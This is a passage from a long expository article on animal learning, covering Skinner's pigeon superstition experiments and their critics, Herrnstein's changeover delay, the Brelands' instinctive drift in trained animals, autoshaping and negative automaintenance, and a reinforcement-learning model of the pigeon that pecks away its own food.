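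Skinner's account has trouble explaining interim activities because food rarely came right after them. The way the terminal response developed is stronger evidence against it. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. That habit disappeared abruptly, though it should have become entrenched if food strengthens whatever comes just before it. One bird switched to pecking the wall in its eighth session. It had not pecked in any earlier session, yet it pecked at nearly full strength from the start.

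Pecking also followed the odds of food closely. None of the varying intervals happened to fall between 13 and 21 seconds, and in that stretch two birds pecked slightly less and one of them briefly went back to turning. When the researchers required two of the birds to peck a key for their food, the general pattern hardly changed. They suspected that the requirement mainly determined where a pigeon pecked, not whether it pecked.

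Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that feeding a pigeon on a timetable brings out food-related behavior before the food arrives, much as in Pavlovian learning, and that reinforcement then selects among the acts the situation has already produced. Accidental timing may still have helped keep the pecking going, since once a bird was pecking, food followed its pecks at every delivery. Their account also doesn't cover everything Skinner saw. They thought some of his rituals were probably interim activities, which occur earlier in the wait for food and can be very striking early in training. But his hopping bird kept hopping until the food arrived, when their account would predict pecking.

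Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested the accident account more directly in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. They rewarded two pigeons for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles, then switched all four to free food every 15 seconds. Each bird was already doing its trained act when the free food arrived, which gave that act a large advantage over others, but both acts declined rapidly. All four birds ended up stepping from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts, much like untrained birds. The observer scoring them didn't know which act each bird had learned.

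They also repeated Skinner's extinction test with four birds instead of one. After 12 sessions without food, the pigeons stood nearly motionless, and when the food returned, they went back to the same wall-directed movements. Skinner's bird may therefore have shifted between two ordinary pigeon habits. Unlike the other later team, Timberlake and Lucas at first saw no wall pecking, though they eventually got some by using other strains of pigeon and training for longer. Both teams' findings still count against accidental reward as the explanation, since it should have given different birds different habits.

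Skinner wasn't persuaded. In *Upon Further Reflection*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he said he was "quite sure" of his original observation and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. But accepting the observation doesn't require accepting his explanation. A lecture audience would see a pigeon performing an odd routine, but would need several pigeons and a careful record to learn how similar different birds' routines were.

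Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, review the later evidence and find little support for accidental reinforcement. The habits animals develop on free food depend on the species. Doves behave much like pigeons, while chickens almost exclusively scratch and peck at the floor, as the Brelands' chickens did on their platform. In one experiment, 20 students had three levers and received rewards regardless of what they did, but only three of the students developed a consistent superstition. Therapists also give people free attention or food on a timetable to reduce problem behavior such as self-injury. If accidents of timing were powerful, this should often strengthen the behavior instead, but the treatment generally works.

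Accidental timing is thus a poor general explanation of what pigeons do when food arrives on a timer. It's more plausible when an animal already alternates between two acts and a reward for one keeps arriving just after the other.

### Withholding food after a switch

Experimenters often give a pigeon two keys, each with its own variable-interval timer. When a timer runs out, the next peck on that key brings food. The timers run independently, so the left key's timer may run out while the bird is pecking the right key. Unless another rule prevents it, the bird's first peck after switching to the left key can then bring food at once.

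This arrangement does reward switching keys, because food is more likely to be waiting on a key the pigeon has not pecked recently. Suppose food becomes ready on the left key at random, once every three minutes on average. If the pigeon has been away for 10 seconds, the chance that food is waiting is 1 − *e*^(−10/180), or about 5.4 percent. If it last pecked the left key half a second ago, the chance is only 0.3 percent. The first peck after the 10-second absence is therefore about twenty times as likely to produce food. Only the effect on the right-key pecks just before the switch is accidental, because they did nothing to produce the food on the left but were closely followed by it.

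Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, dealt with both by adding a changeover delay. For 1.5 seconds after each switch, no peck could bring food, and if the bird switched again within that time, the delay started over. The invented sequence below shows what the delay changes when a pigeon switches from the right key to the left.

| Time in seconds | The pigeon | Without a delay | With a 1.5-second delay |
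|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Is pecking the right key | Food becomes ready on the left | Food becomes ready on the left |
| 5.5 | Pecks right for the last time | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6.0 | Pecks left for the first time | Food arrives | Nothing, and the delay begins |
| 6.4, 6.8 and 7.2 | Keeps pecking left, unless it is eating | Bird is eating | Nothing |
| 7.5 | Is still at the left key, unless it is eating | Bird is eating | The delay ends |
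| 7.6 | Pecks left again, unless it is eating | Bird is eating | Food arrives |

Without the delay, food arrives half a second after the last peck on the right and rewards the switch itself. With the delay, food arrives 2.1 seconds after that peck, with four unrewarded pecks on the left in between. The food that was ready at 4.0 seconds remains available if the bird stays on the left. If the bird switches back to the right at 6.8 seconds, neither key can deliver food until 8.3 seconds, so a bird that changed keys more often than every 1.5 seconds would never eat.

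Herrnstein tested three pigeons, varying how the food was divided between the keys but keeping the total at about one feeding every minute and a half. The delay greatly reduced switching. It also brought the birds' pecks into line with their rewards, so that the share of pecks on a key roughly equaled the share of food that came from it:

*P*₁ / (*P*₁ + *P*₂) = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂),

where *P* is the number of pecks on each key and *R* the number of rewards. With the delay, the largest departure from this rule was about 8 percentage points. Without it, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from the left key made only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks there.

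The second comparison is weaker than it looks because some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. Herrnstein had first trained the birds to alternate between the keys almost perfectly. Soon after that training, he tested two of them on unequal schedules without the delay, for only 18 and 16 sessions. They then had 43 and 45 sessions on the same schedules with the delay. The evidence for the delay's effect on switching is stronger, and *Reinforcing Staying and Switching While Using a Changeover Delay* found a similar effect in rats, which stayed longer on each side when there was a delay.

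In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) tested a changeover delay on people. Pressing one button earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, and pressing a second button never did. Many people kept pressing the second button because a rewarded press on the first often followed soon after. Most also reported that the first button worked only after a certain number of presses on the second. Adding the changeover delay, which prevented a press on the first button from being rewarded too soon after a press on the second, reduced or ended the useless presses.

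This is the best evidence for accidental reinforcement, since pressing the second button could never produce a reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez object that rewarding one act can make similar acts more common without any accident of timing. The delay doesn't settle the question, because it both separates the useless press from the reward and makes each useless press postpone the next chance at a reward. People might stop for either reason, though the distinction matters little to someone who only wants the pressing to stop.

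### What the delay costs and when it fails

One drawback of the delay is lost time. A pigeon that changed keys 300 times in one of Herrnstein's 90-minute sessions, and waited out the delay each time, would spend seven and a half minutes unable to earn food. The delay also penalizes useful switches as much as useless ones. When experimenters raised it from 2 seconds to as much as 12.5, pigeons spent less of their time on the poorer of two keys and collected a smaller share of their food there.

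The delay can also distort what an experimenter is trying to measure. Herrnstein showed that the matching rule follows if pecking on each key is proportional to the food it yields, *P* = *kR*, because the constant *k* then cancels out. But animals with only one key or lever respond more than this equation predicts when rewards are rare, or less when they are frequent. Herrnstein thought the delay corrected this by discouraging visits to a poor key, where each visit now took several pecks, and by adding pecks to each visit to a rich one. On this account, the match was partly a product of the delay, and he suspected that a longer delay might push the birds too far toward the richer key.

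*Changeover delay and concurrent schedules*, which tested hens with delays of up to 15 seconds, found instead that any delay generally made the hens more sensitive to the difference in reward rates, but longer delays didn't consistently increase this sensitivity. The hens still responded less strongly to the difference than perfect matching requires. A short delay seems to provide most of the benefit, at least in hens. Bosch (1983) noted in *Effects of the Changeover Delay on Interchangeover Responding in Concurrent Schedules* that by the 1980s experimenters assumed they needed the delay to keep the two schedules independent.

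Catania and Cutts found that the delay could also fail outright. Some people developed complex superstitions even though it had been in force from the start of the session. For example, a person might press the useless button three times, work the good button for a couple of seconds, get a reward, and then repeat the whole sequence. The delay would then be part of the routine, even though it separated the useless presses from the reward.

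This remedy also works only on behavior the apparatus can detect. A pair of keys registers every switch between them, but Skinner's feeding clock could not detect a turn or a toss of the head. A person watching can sometimes catch what the equipment misses. In the few reports of free rewards accidentally sustaining problem behavior, therapists quickly reversed the effect by holding back any reward that came due within a few seconds of the behavior, according to Ingvarsson and Fernandez.

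Withholding food is least reliable when the food itself prompts the unwanted act. Timberlake and Lucas gave four untrained pigeons free food every 15 seconds, but canceled the delivery if a bird was close to the hopper after the first three seconds of the interval. All four still began stepping and bobbing along the hopper wall. One soon moved away and stood still, and two gradually shifted to circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber. The fourth stayed at the wall and kept stepping and bobbing, even though it lost food by doing so.

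## Instinctive drift in the Brelands' trained animals

Keller and Marian Breland had run into the same kind of trouble with animals they trained for a living, more than twenty years before the laboratory pigeon that kept bobbing at the hopper wall while it lost food. They had been so confident in Skinner's methods that they left graduate school without their doctorates, according to University of Central Arkansas' *Biography*, and Marian had proofread his 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms*. Their company, Animal Behavior Enterprises, opened in 1947 and trained animals for fairs, museums, department store displays and television commercials. In 1955 they opened their own attraction, the IQ Zoo, in Hot Springs, Arkansas. Most of the company's projects went beyond the zoo, as Bihm, Gillaspy and Abbott (2010) point out in *More Misbehavior of Organisms*, and some were for the military.

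By 1961 the Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. Ten years earlier they had reported that laboratory principles worked well outside the laboratory, and they still thought so. But they had also seen many animals learn a behavior and later stop performing it correctly. They described some of these cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, a title that St. Bonaventure University calls a playful jab at Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*.

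The Brelands' business was a good place to notice such failures. An exhibitor trains one chicken after another to do the same trick and needs each one to keep doing it for months. A problem that takes weeks to develop, or that affects one bird in five, will eventually spoil a show, but it might not appear in a short experiment on a few rats.

### Five exhibits that broke down

In the mildest case, chickens that only had to stand on a platform scratched at it, though they lost no food by doing so. About another quarter of the birds did something else, such as pecking at spots. The scratching became more persistent as the Brelands lengthened the wait.

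Breland and Breland trained a tame raccoon with a good appetite, and it easily learned to pick up a coin. They then required it to drop the coin into a five-inch metal box, but it had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before it released the coin and got its food. When it had to deposit two coins to get food, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box without dropping them, sometimes for minutes. The habit kept getting worse, although rubbing earned nothing and lost the raccoon food. The Brelands gave up on the display they had wanted, of a raccoon putting money in a piggy bank.

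Another exhibit dispensed small toys in plastic capsules. When a light came on, a chicken pulled a loop that released a capsule onto a 16-inch slide, then knocked the capsule off the end to the customer with a peck or two. The feeder operated only after that. Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20 percent of them, after knocking out a few capsules, began to grab them, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor. A capsule in the cage earned no food, yet some chickens pulled in more than half of theirs. The Brelands had first taught each bird to peck at capsules that they set down by hand, and the problem hardly ever appeared until the capsules came rolling down the slide.

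A moving object also caused the trouble in the baseball exhibit. A chicken stood in a four-foot cage beside a miniature field, reached through an opening at one end and pulled a loop to swing a bat. If the ball got past the toy players and hit the back fence, a feeder at the far end of the cage delivered food, and the chicken ran to eat it. This worked until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. Well-trained chickens then became wildly excited when the ball moved. They jumped onto the field and chased it, pecking it in every direction and onto the floor. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so nobody could have rewarded them for pecking it.

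The Brelands counted the pigs among their most baffling cases. A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five for each feeding. Pig after pig learned this very fast and at first ran back and forth eagerly, but slowed down over weeks or months. The pig would still run to fetch each coin, but on the way back it repeatedly dropped the coin, pushed it along with its snout and tossed it in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. At that pace, a pig that had to deliver four coins per feeding would eat six times an hour. If we assume it had once needed a leisurely 15 seconds per coin, it would have eaten 60 times an hour.

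The paper also briefly lists other failures. Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards, porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they worked with, cats would not leave the feeder, and rabbits would not go to it. A whale that swallows a ball may be drifting toward feeding, but a rabbit that stays away from its food hasn't replaced a learned act with a way of getting food, and may simply be frightened.

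### Why least effort and reward could not explain it

In each of the five main cases, the animals ended up doing something their species does to get food. Chickens scratch the ground before they eat and hammer at seed pods and insects. Raccoons rub and dip their food, which may take the shell off a crayfish, and pigs root. The Brelands summarized their general principle as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." Their longer version adds that the animal must have strong instinctive behaviors close to the learned act and that the training must go on for some time.

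Two ordinary ideas about learning predict that the Brelands' pigs would carry their coins straight to the bank instead of stopping to root at them. According to the law of least effort, an animal that can get the same reward in several ways settles on the least tiring one, and carrying the coin is less work than rooting at it. A reward also strengthens an act most when it follows quickly, and a pig that simply carries its coin eats sooner. The Brelands couldn't blame poor training either, because their pigs had started out doing the job quickly and neatly.

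The Brelands considered whether the pigs were slow because they weren't hungry enough. But when they made the pigs much hungrier, the rooting grew stronger, until the animals were no longer getting enough to eat in a day. The Brelands concluded that hunger intensifies drift, but the evidence from the pigs alone doesn't quite establish this. The rooting was already getting worse every day, so the extra weeks of practice might explain the change just as well as the extra hunger. Rooting also made the pigs eat less, which made them hungrier, so cause and effect are harder to separate. Poor appetite wasn't the problem, though, because then hunger should have made the pigs faster.

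Another possible explanation was accidental reinforcement, which Skinner had proposed for his pigeons. The Brelands conceded that it might explain the scratching chickens, whose food always arrived while they scratched. It could perhaps explain the pigs too, since a pig that roots a coin along the ground eventually deposits it and gets fed, so food does follow rooting, though after a delay. It explains the capsules poorly, because a chicken that dragged one into the cage lost the food it would have earned. It doesn't explain the baseball at all, because the chickens chased it as soon as they could reach it.

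The Brelands blamed three of behaviorists' unstated assumptions: that an animal arrives at the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that an animal can learn to make any response to any stimulus about equally well. After 14 years of training animals, they considered all three untenable. They argued that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and how it lives in the wild.

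Controlled experiments also counted against the assumption that everything is equally learnable. Garcia (1981) recalls one that he and a colleague published in 1966, after several journals had rejected the paper. When thirsty rats licked a drinking spout, they got either a sweet taste or a light and a clicking sound. The experimenters then punished drinking with either a foot shock or X-rays that made the rats ill. Shocked rats avoided water that came with the light and clicks but not sweet water, and rats that had been made ill did the reverse. The rats could notice both signals, and both punishments were strong enough to matter, since each worked in one of the two pairings.

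Like the signals in Garcia's experiment, responses differ in how easily animals learn to connect them with a particular outcome. Pigeons easily learn to peck a key for food, and they need only one trial to learn to fly off a perch when a signal warns of shock. But they have great difficulty learning to peck a key to avoid a shock, according to Psych Web's *The Decline of Old Assumptions*.

### Skilled observers without control groups

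Washburn and Whitham (2018) call the Brelands' cases anecdotes. That is a fair description of the raccoon case, since the Brelands describe only one raccoon. The pigs and the capsule chickens are better evidence, because experienced trainers saw the same failure in many animals and gave a rough rate for the chickens. But the Brelands didn't report how many chickens they had tried, how hungry the pigs were, or how the pigs' speed changed from week to week. They also picked their examples "more or less at random" from their failures. To judge how reliable the principle is, one would also need to know how many animals did similar jobs for years without trouble.

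Two of the cases include a rough comparison. Chickens played baseball properly with the cage in place but chased the ball without the cage. Chickens also pecked properly at stationary capsules before some of them began grabbing rolling ones. The baseball comparison is cleaner, because the birds in the capsule case had also had more training by the time the capsules rolled, and that alone might have caused the grabbing.

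There is nothing similar for the pigs. A good control would use a second group of equally hungry pigs that earned the same food by pressing a panel with the shoulder, which gives a pig nothing to root at. If these pigs kept up their pace for months while the pigs carrying coins slowed down, then age, boredom and fatigue could not explain the difference. Psychologists later studied drift in the laboratory, but the 1961 paper has no experiment of this kind.

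The principle is also imprecise. The Brelands didn't define how close an instinct must be to the trained act, and in these cases they named the instinct after they had seen the failure. They offered both seed pods and insects as explanations for why chickens pounded the capsules, which suggests that some suitable instinct is usually easy to find. The principle also doesn't explain why only one chicken in five dragged capsules into its cage, when the others presumably had much the same instincts.

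Later retellings can make the cases sound more extreme than they were. *Evolutionary Influences*, from the University of Central Arkansas, says the pigs' rooting was completely ineffective in getting them food. In the original account, the pigs kept delivering coins and eating, but too slowly to get enough food.

### Working with the instinct or keeping it out

The Brelands couldn't get most of the chickens to stand still, so they changed the show. In the new version, a bantam came out of a compartment, pulled a loop that started a four-note tune, stepped onto a disc and scratched at it for 15 seconds until the feeder went off. Spectators saw a chicken turn on a jukebox and dance, but the bird still only had to keep its weight on the disc. Each dance took about 30 scratches, at roughly two a second, so a bird that made 10,000 scratches in its three-hour working day gave about 330 performances,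 or about one every half minute.

The company used the same idea in other acts. Ducks dabble for food, and a duck that dabbles over the strings of a guitar appears to play it. According to the University of Central Arkansas, animals at the IQ Zoo seldom had to do anything new to them. This solution changes the intended behavior to fit the animal, which works for a showman who can use a dancing chicken as readily as a standing one, but not for someone who needs the coins in the bank.

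The Brelands put the cage back for the baseball chickens, so the birds could still see the ball move but couldn't reach it. Such a barrier is easy to add and leaves the task unchanged, but it works only if the animal can do its job without touching the object that sets off the instinct. It wouldn't work for the pigs, because they had to carry their coins.

People who build equipment for pigs still face this problem. *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* (2022) reports that pigs broke the first device and that rooting caused trouble. The researchers solved some of these problems by restricting access to the space under the screen and moving the food dispenser. Pigs also swiped at the buttons on the screen, while the software expected a press and a release. One remedy the researchers suggest is to count the response as soon as the pig presses, so that a swipe also counts.

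A popular story about how the Brelands solved the raccoon problem is plausible but unconfirmed. In Psych Web's version, they gave up on coins and trained the raccoon to play basketball with a ball so large that it didn't try to wash it. The company did have raccoons that played basketball. The University of Central Arkansas has pictures of them, and a Macmillan textbook mentions them in a caption, but neither connects the basketball with the coins. The 1961 paper reports only that the piggy bank display wasn't feasible, and Psych Web cites no source for the rest. The story still needs support from a passage in the Brelands' later textbook, *Animal Behavior* (1966). The raccoons may already have been playing basketball when the coin trouble began. Even if the Brelands did make the switch, the ball's size may not have been what mattered, because the raccoon was at its worst when it had two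 coins to rub together, and a raccoon playing basketball presumably handles one ball at a time.

The Brelands reported no cure for instinctive drift in the pigs or the capsule chickens, though they could presumably have used the four in five chickens that did the job properly.

### Hostile and friendly readers

In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey called the reaction to the paper "dramatic". She remembered a warm welcome from biologists, anthropologists and psychologists who had been waiting for somebody to take species differences seriously again. Many behavior analysts, who worked in Skinner's tradition, thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. "Skinner took it that way himself at first," she said, "but we made up with him." She thought that Keller, who was outspoken, had probably said things that some people took the wrong way.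 She was recalling events from forty years earlier, but she had little reason to invent a quarrel with Skinner, an old friend.

The paper's wording contributed to the misunderstanding. The Brelands wrote that they didn't mean to disparage conditioning techniques, but they also called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory." They added that studying natural animal behavior had recently improved their practical control of animals more than reports from American learning laboratories had.

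The Brelands kept using reinforcement in their own work. In the early 1960s they taught training methods to the staff of the Navy's marine mammal program, and had them practice on chickens first, according to the University of Central Arkansas. *Operant Psychology Makes a Splash* reviews their part in bringing operant methods to commercial marine parks in the same period. Their company continued after Keller died in 1965, and over 47 years in all it trained more than 15,000 animals of 140 species.

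Skinner replied in print in 1977, in an exchange with the psychologist Richard Herrnstein about how behaviorism had evolved. Critics had accused behavior analysts of explaining everything by upbringing and nothing by heredity. Midgley (1997) quotes Skinner's answer that the field stood "on the middle ground." He explained innate behavior by phylogenic contingencies, the consequences that acts had for survival and reproduction over a species' evolution, and learned behavior by ontogenic contingencies, the consequences that an animal meets in its own lifetime. He also denied ever having implied that all animals start out equal when it comes to conditioning.

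This answer can account for the pigs having two competing habits, since their ancestors got food by rooting and they themselves got food by carrying coins. But it doesn't predict which history will determine their behavior, or why they would carry coins for a month and then start rooting instead. It also only partly answers the Brelands' complaint that nothing in their behaviorist training had prepared them for these failures, because Skinner could accept instinct in principle while his students trained pigs without considering it.

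By 1971 Staddon and Simmelhag were listing instinctive drift among the anomalies that a theory of learning had to deal with. In *Misbehavior* (1993), Marian and her second husband, Robert Bailey, reported that the vast majority of behavior analysts had come to accept instinctive behavior, though perhaps under another name. The Baileys were not neutral on the subject, but the raccoon has since become a standard example even among people who build mathematical models of learning. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016) accounts for the raccoon's behavior by giving the simulated animal built-in tendencies to respond to certain stimuli with certain acts.

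## Why animals drift at the cost of their own reward

The Brelands' pigs rooted at coins instead of banking them, which the reward for banking can't explain. The best explanation so far is that an animal in a reward scheme learns both which act brings food and which objects and signals come before it. The animal tends to approach and handle those objects and signals whether or not that helps it get food. Experimenters first showed this with pigeons and a lit key, then reproduced drift in rats, and later modeled the conflict between the two kinds of learning with equations.

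### Pecking a light that only predicts food

In the 1960s, an experimenter who wanted a pigeon to peck a key normally had to shape the bird first. Brown and Jenkins tested whether they could skip that step in a 1968 experiment, which Lewon and Domjan describe. The key lit up shortly before a feeder delivered grain, and the grain came whether or not the bird pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key within two sessions of 80 trials. Most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials. Psychologists call this autoshaping, because the birds seem to shape themselves.

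Accidental reinforcement can't explain the first peck, since no food had yet followed a peck. Brown and Jenkins therefore focused on when the first peck came. It came more readily when the light preceded the food than when the food preceded the light or the two arrived separately. Later pecks are harder to interpret because food followed them and may have strengthened them.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) report in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that pigeons peck reliably sooner under autoshaping, where food comes every time the key lights up, than when food comes only on trials in which they peck. Part of the reason may be that a bird that hasn't pecked yet gets no food under the second rule. But the result also means that some of what looks like successful reward training is the animal's response to a signal for food.

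### Pecking that cancels the food

In 1969 Williams and Williams made sure that food could not be rewarding the pecks. They lit the key for six seconds and then delivered grain, but a peck turned off the light and canceled the grain for that trial. A pigeon could therefore get every meal by never pecking the key.

All ten birds that worked under this rule from the start began to peck, at quite different rates, and nine kept pecking. Other pigeons had earned food by pecking before the rule changed, and they pecked only slightly less over more than 1,000 trials afterward. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one pigeon in the experiment collected more than 90 percent of the food. The paper's simulated birds, built to match the other pigeons, lose almost half of the 50 meals available in each session.

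This result is called negative automaintenance, and experimenters have also found it in rats and rabbits. Sheffield had earlier withheld food from dogs whenever they salivated at the signal for it, and one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials. The pigeon's pecking is more surprising because a pigeon can control where it puts its beak, while a dog may be unable to hold back its saliva.

Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared trials with a red key, where a peck canceled the grain, and trials with a white key, where pecks made no difference. Canceled meals also make the red key a worse predictor of food, so they matched how often food followed the two colors. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it didn't stop them pecking.

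Williams and Williams found something similar when they lit a second key beside the first and made pecks at it harmless. The pigeons came to favor the harmless key and so got more of their food. When the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the birds soon changed which key they pecked. Learning where to peck was evidently much easier for them than learning not to peck. They also pecked a key that stayed lit all the time when it was the only one, but they preferred a key that lit up just before food, so they weren't simply pecking at anything bright.

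A single act may combine two kinds of behavior. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that a pigeon's first pecks at a key are brief whatever the procedure, and that rewarding brief pecks doesn't change how often they occur, though longer pecks do respond to reward. They proposed that brief pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding, while long ones depend on the reward for pecking. The difference wouldn't show up in data from a switch that counts both kinds alike.

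Pigeons in some other experiments pecked less persistently. Hursh and colleagues (1974) found that most of their pigeons never started pecking, and suggested that the light going off may have rewarded the others. In a later experiment, Sanabria and colleagues found that harmful pecks fell to about the level that remains after ordinary extinction. Their key stayed lit for a fixed time whether or not the bird pecked, whereas in the 1969 experiment a peck turned it off. If the light going off is rewarding, one would expect more persistent pecking in the 1969 experiment.

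That explanation doesn't fit the two-key experiment, though, where the pigeons preferred the key that their pecks could not turn off. It seems safe to conclude that many pigeons will keep pecking even when it loses them food. How many do so, and how much food they lose, probably depends on the procedure and the bird.

### Rats with ball bearings, and mice with crickets

Unlike the pigeons, which could ignore the key and still eat, the Brelands' pigs had to handle their coins to earn anything. In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes and colleagues (1978) recreated the pigs' situation in the laboratory with rats, which had to get a ball bearing and drop it into a hole for food or water. Many rats were slow to deliver the ball and often tried to chew it first, much as the Brelands' raccoon had held on to its coins. Deliveries tended to take longer when the rats worked for food than for water, and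 longer still when the experimenters substituted nylon balls.

The evidence on whether hunger increases drift is mixed. The Brelands reported that hungrier pigs rooted more, and later summaries of drift often repeat this. Boakes and colleagues varied both how deprived their rats were and how much food they got just before a session, and found no effect on how long the rats took to deliver the ball. These changes did affect other measures of the rats' performance, so they were large enough to matter. The rat result deserves more weight because a second set of rats gave similar results. Still, delivery time is only one measure of drift, and rats handling balls may behave differently from pigs handling coins.

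Boakes and colleagues couldn't explain why earlier token experiments had not reported the same trouble. Wolfe's chimpanzees, for example, had spent their poker chips at a vending machine with no reported difficulty in letting go of them.

These rats had to pick up the ball, so the task itself required some of the handling. But William Timberlake, working with Wahl and King, reported in 1982 that rats also handle a rolling bearing that predicts food, even when handling it has no effect on whether the food arrives. Laboratory rats that have never met live prey dig at the bearing, chase it, seize it, carry it off, bite it and turn it over in their forepaws, as rats do with insects.

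If rats treat the bearing as prey, species that hunt more should respond to it more. Timberlake and Washburne tested this with seven kinds of rodent in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* (1989). They first ranked the rodents by diet, using field reports of stomach contents and feeding. They then dropped a live cricket into the home cages of six laboratory-raised adults of each kind and timed how long each animal took to start eating, up to ten minutes.

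| Rodent, from most to least carnivorous | Animals that killed the cricket | Average time before eating |
|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 9 seconds |
| California mouse | 100% | 24 seconds |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 129 seconds |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 140 seconds |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 403 seconds |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 408 seconds |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 600 seconds |

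Four animals of each kind also encountered ten rolling ball bearings a day. In some sessions the bearing came alone, in others a food pellet followed it, and in others the animal had to touch the bearing to get the pellet. The more carnivorous kinds approached and touched the bearing more often, and many animals handled it the way their kind handled crickets. The ranking by diet correlated at 0.88 with approaches to a bearing that came without food, and at 0.81 with approaches when the animals had to touch it for food.

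These figures come from only seven species, and the California mouse was hard to rank. Ranking it fourth instead of second lowers the correlations to 0.71 and 0.69, neither of which is statistically significant. The correlation for live crickets is 0.89 even under the less favorable ranking.

### A substitute for food, or something to hunt

One explanation for this drift goes back to Pavlov. A signal that regularly comes before food becomes a substitute for food, and the animal starts to treat it like food. On this view, a raccoon clutches its coin because it is treating the coin as something to eat.

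The substitution account predicts that the misdirected act will match the reward, and good evidence shows that it often does. In one autoshaping experiment that Lewon and Domjan describe, a lit lever slid into a rat's cage for 15 seconds before each reward. Rats rewarded with food licked and gnawed the lever, while those rewarded with electrical brain stimulation mostly sniffed and pawed it. The ball-carrying rats' chewing and slow deliveries also fit the account, since a rat has less reason to chew a ball that stands for water.

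The substitution account has more trouble explaining why different signals for the same food produce different behavior. When Cleland and Davey paired food with a light, rats came to approach the light, but when they paired it with a clicker, the rats went to the food cup instead. Staddon and Simmelhag had already judged that substitution described drift better than reward did, though not quite satisfactorily. They pointed out that theories built on salivation do not explain why a pigeon aims its pecks at the key. Rats also chase a ball bearing that predicts a food pellet, although they don't need to chase the pellet itself.

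In Timberlake's alternative, known as behavior systems, each species has an organized way of getting food. This system includes sensitivity to certain kinds of stimuli, ready-made movements, its own motivation, and limits on what experience can change. A signal for food brings out the parts of the system that suit it. A rat will hunt a ball bearing simply because it is small, it moves, and food arrives soon after it.

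Both accounts predict that an animal will direct food-related behavior at an object it has to exchange for food. Their predictions differ when the experimenter changes the object or the species but not the food. If the object is a food substitute, whether it rolls or lies still shouldn't matter much. If the animal is using its hunting behavior, a rolling object should provoke chasing, more so in insect-eating species than in plant-eating ones.

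The rodent comparison favors Timberlake's account on this point. The approaches to bearings that came without food are especially hard for the substitution account to explain, because a bearing that has never predicted food can't have become a substitute for it. The Brelands' chickens also fit Timberlake's account, since they rarely grabbed capsules until the capsules rolled. Timberlake and Washburne also mention that earlier poisoning stopped rats from eating but not from making predatory responses to the bearing. A rat that regarded the bearing as food should presumably have lost interest in it too.

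Researchers can fit behavior systems to a failure after the fact, just as they can with the Brelands' own principle. Ranking the rodents by diet before the test was a good way to avoid this. Timberlake (2001) recommends starting from how an animal lives. He gives the example of the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who moved landmarks around a digger wasp's burrow and found that the wasp memorizes their positions before it leaves to hunt.

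### A model of the conflict

Neither account says how much food an animal will lose. Dayan and colleagues addressed that with a small reinforcement learning model of the pigeon whose pecks cancel its food. On each trial the simulated bird either waits, which earns a reward of 1, or pecks, which earns 0. It keeps an estimate *v* of how much food the lit key predicts, and revises it after every trial:

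new *v* = *v* + *η*(*r* − *v*).

Here *r* is the reward on that trial and *η* is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far one trial shifts the estimate. The bird also uses the same rule to estimate what each act earns, *q*(wait) and *q*(peck), but updates each estimate only after doing that act. With enough experience, *q*(wait) approaches 1 and *q*(peck) approaches 0, so the bird has correctly learned what each act earns.

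The probability that it waits depends on *d*, the strength of its tendency to wait minus the strength of its tendency to peck:

*p*(wait) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*μd*)).

The number *μ* determines how consistently the bird chooses the stronger tendency. If *d* depended only on the learned values, it would equal *q*(wait) − *q*(peck). With *μ* at 5, an experienced bird would then wait on 99.3 percent of trials and lose almost no reward.

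Dayan and colleagues add a Pavlovian pull toward the key, which is as strong as the food the key predicts. A weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, divides control between this pull and the learned values. The two tendencies become

waiting: (1 − *ω*)(*q*(wait) − *v*),

pecking: (1 − *ω*)(*q*(peck) − *v*) + *ωv*,

and subtracting the second from the first gives

*d* = (1 − *ω*)(*q*(wait) − *q*(peck)) − *ωv*.

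Suppose *ω* is 0.8, *μ* is 5, and the bird knows exactly what each act earns. If it has lately waited on nine trials in ten, *v* is 0.9. Then *d* is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or −0.52, and the probability of waiting is about 7 percent. The bird now pecks almost every time and loses its food, so the key predicts less food and the pull weakens. If *v* falls to 0.1, *d* rises to 0.12 and the probability of waiting rises to about 65 percent. Food then becomes more frequent and the pull grows again.

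At the balance point, the share of trials on which the bird waits equals the value of the key, because waiting brings food. For this bird, that share is 37.6 percent, so it gets about 19 meals in a session of 50 trials when it could have had nearly all 50. The table gives the balance point for other weights, with *μ* still at 5.

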